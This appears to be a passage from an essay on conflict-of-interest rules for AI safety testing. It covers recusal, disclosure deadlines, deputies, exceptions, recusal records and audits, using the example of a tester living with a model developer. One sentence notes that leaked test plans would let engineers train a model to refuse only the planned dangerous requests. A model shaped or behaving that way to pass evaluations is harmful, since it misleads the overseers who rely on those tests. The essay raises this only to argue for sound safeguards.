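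Recusal can reveal a relationship even if the register never leaks. If Leila steps aside from only one model all year, her colleagues will wonder about her relationship with Owen. The company could disguise the reason by giving some of her work to a deputy at random. Suppose Leila's office makes 20 sign-offs a year and the deputy always takes four of them. If she steps aside from one more because of Owen, the deputy handles five, and colleagues can't tell which one reflects a personal tie. The routine handovers also give the deputy practice.

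### When to report a new tie

A yearly form is too slow for new ties. A tie that began at a random point in the year would go unreported for six months on average. In that time, a company that released a model every two months would release about three. Apart Research's 48-hour limit, however, is too short.

Separating the duty to step aside from the duty to disclose would help. Leila would have to step aside at once from any decision in which she doubted her own impartiality, without saying why. She would then have 30 days to register the relationship, the same period the PHS allows for a new financial interest. If the relationship ended after a week, she would have missed a few meetings but would not have had to disclose it.

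People could abuse this freedom to avoid unpopular decisions. A tester who dreaded failing an important model might claim a vague conflict and leave the job to someone else. The 30-day limit discourages that, because by then she must either register a tie or return to the job.

### Matching the response to the tie

Full recusal for every acquaintance would cost the company some of its expertise, as the study of NIH grants suggests, so the response could have four levels:

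- **A note in the register.** This is enough for a distant tie or a small role, such as a former colleague who has one vote among many.
- **A second reviewer.** Someone without the tie looks at the same evidence and reaches a view before hearing the first reviewer's. This suits friends and recent collaborators whose knowledge the company needs.
- **Recusal.** Partners, close relatives, household members and people with a large financial interest stay out of the decision and the work that leads up to it.
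- **A change of job or reporting line.** The company would need this when one person would otherwise have to step aside from most of their work.

The factors in the federal impartiality rule can guide the choice between them, especially how much discretion the person has and how hard it would be to find a replacement.

Leila should recuse herself well before the final vote. She shouldn't choose the tests for Owen's model, set the pass mark or decide how many times to repeat a failed trial. She also shouldn't see the test plan, because no company can control what a couple discuss in private. If Owen learned which dangerous requests her team intended to try, his engineers could train the model to refuse only those and not similar ones.

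Leila also decides her staff's pay and promotion, so an engineer who reports to her may hesitate to fail a model made by the man Leila lives with, even if Leila never mentions it. The Swedish grant reviewers favoured their colleagues' associates even though those colleagues had stepped aside. For this release, the testers should report to someone else, who should also write the part of their appraisals that covers it.

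### The burden on the couple

The rule could spare the junior partner by placing the duty to report on the person with the safety role. If Leila lived with a trainee on Owen's team, she would report the relationship and recuse herself from that team's model. The trainee would keep the same work and couldn't be punished if Leila failed to report.

Recusal gets harder when the junior partner has the safety role. Suppose a newly hired tester lives with a vice-president whose division builds all the company's large models. She would have to step aside from nearly everything important, while the vice-president gave up nothing. The company should then offer her equivalent work at the same pay, or give someone else the vice-president's responsibility for release decisions. If it always reassigns the junior partner, talented people will learn to avoid either joining the safety team or entering such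 relationships.

Recusal can also hurt someone as senior as Leila, since Owen's model may be the most important release of the year. Her appraisers should treat recusal like jury service and count it neither for nor against her. Otherwise she has a good reason not to disclose the relationship.

### Deputies in a small field

A company should name a deputy for each safety sign-off in advance. If it has to find a replacement at the last minute, under pressure to release, it may pick whoever is likely to agree. The deputy needs the same access, enough time to do the work and the power to say no, and shouldn't be someone who normally reports to the person stepping aside.

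A single deputy won't always be enough. If each of two qualified people had a 20% chance of a disqualifying tie to the team behind a release, and these chances were independent, both would be unavailable for

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of releases. But ties in a small field tend to cluster, because the same people studied, worked and lived together. If one person's tie raised the other's chance to 50%, both would be unavailable for 10%. It would help to choose the second deputy from a different background, perhaps an outside evaluator or someone from a different office.

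Sometimes no suitable replacement will be available. The federal rule gives the example of a tax official whose child takes a management job at a company that the official has nearly finished auditing. An ethics official might let the tax official continue the audit because nobody else knows the case well and other people will check the result. A company could make the same exception if an independent director approved it in writing, a second reviewer examined the evidence and the permission ended with that release.

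Exceptions of this kind tend to become routine because the existing expert is always the most convenient choice. If a company has granted the same person an exception for three releases in a row, its main problem is that it has no plan to train another expert. It should have to hire or train a replacement by a fixed date.

### Recusal records and reports from colleagues

The government's impartiality rule generally doesn't require officials to file a written statement when they step aside, though it describes keeping a record as often prudent. A written record should be compulsory for an AI release. It should give the date Leila stepped aside, what she had already seen or decided, and who took over. If she had chosen half the tests before she registered the tie, the deputy needs to know so that he can choose them again.

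When a company learns of a relationship late, it should review the decisions the relationship may have affected, as the US Public Health Service requires for research. AI companies can do this more easily than most laboratories. If they have kept the model and the test logs, a reviewer without the relationship can often repeat the tests or rescore the old results. If the original score proves too generous, that wouldn't prove that affection was the cause, but the company would know which safeguards to fix.

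Colleagues will sometimes notice a relationship that the couple haven't registered. They should be able to tell the keeper of the register in confidence, and should need to name only the decision and the person who may have a conflict. The keeper could reply that the matter was being handled without confirming that any relationship existed. If the relationship was unregistered, the keeper would ask the person privately before doing anything else.

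Such a channel could also attract gossip and grudges. Requiring each report to name a specific safety decision would exclude reports about private lives that have nothing to do with one. The keeper should also watch for false claims of a conflict. NeurIPS and ICML both warn that they may reject papers unread if authors declare false conflicts to influence the choice of reviewers. In a company, a project leader who feared a strict tester might falsely claim a friendship with her to have her taken off the project.

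### Compliance without effect

A company could adopt all of this and change very little. Leila could formally step aside and then call the deputy each evening for news, or the deputy could sign whatever the release team sent him. Under Delaware's section 144, following the right steps protects directors from liability whether or not the disinterested directors thought hard about the deal, so the procedure can become valuable for its own sake.

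Counting recusals provides a crude check. Suppose the rule covers 40 people and each has a 10% chance in a given year of having a tie that requires one. If people are reporting honestly, the chance of a year without a single recusal is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

If a company reports no personal relationships among its staff, it is more likely that employees aren't disclosing them than that none exist. The company could publish the yearly number of recusals and exceptions without naming anyone, though in a very small team people might be able to identify a couple from the number alone.

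The count wouldn't show whether the deputies were doing their job. An outside evaluator could check this with the same blind second review that would test for favouritism, as long as the sample included some recusals. If deputies approved models that the evaluator would have held back, the company would know that replacing Leila had not been enough. The evaluator would need the recusal record as well as the test results, and the company should agree to share both before a disputed release gives it a reason to refuse.
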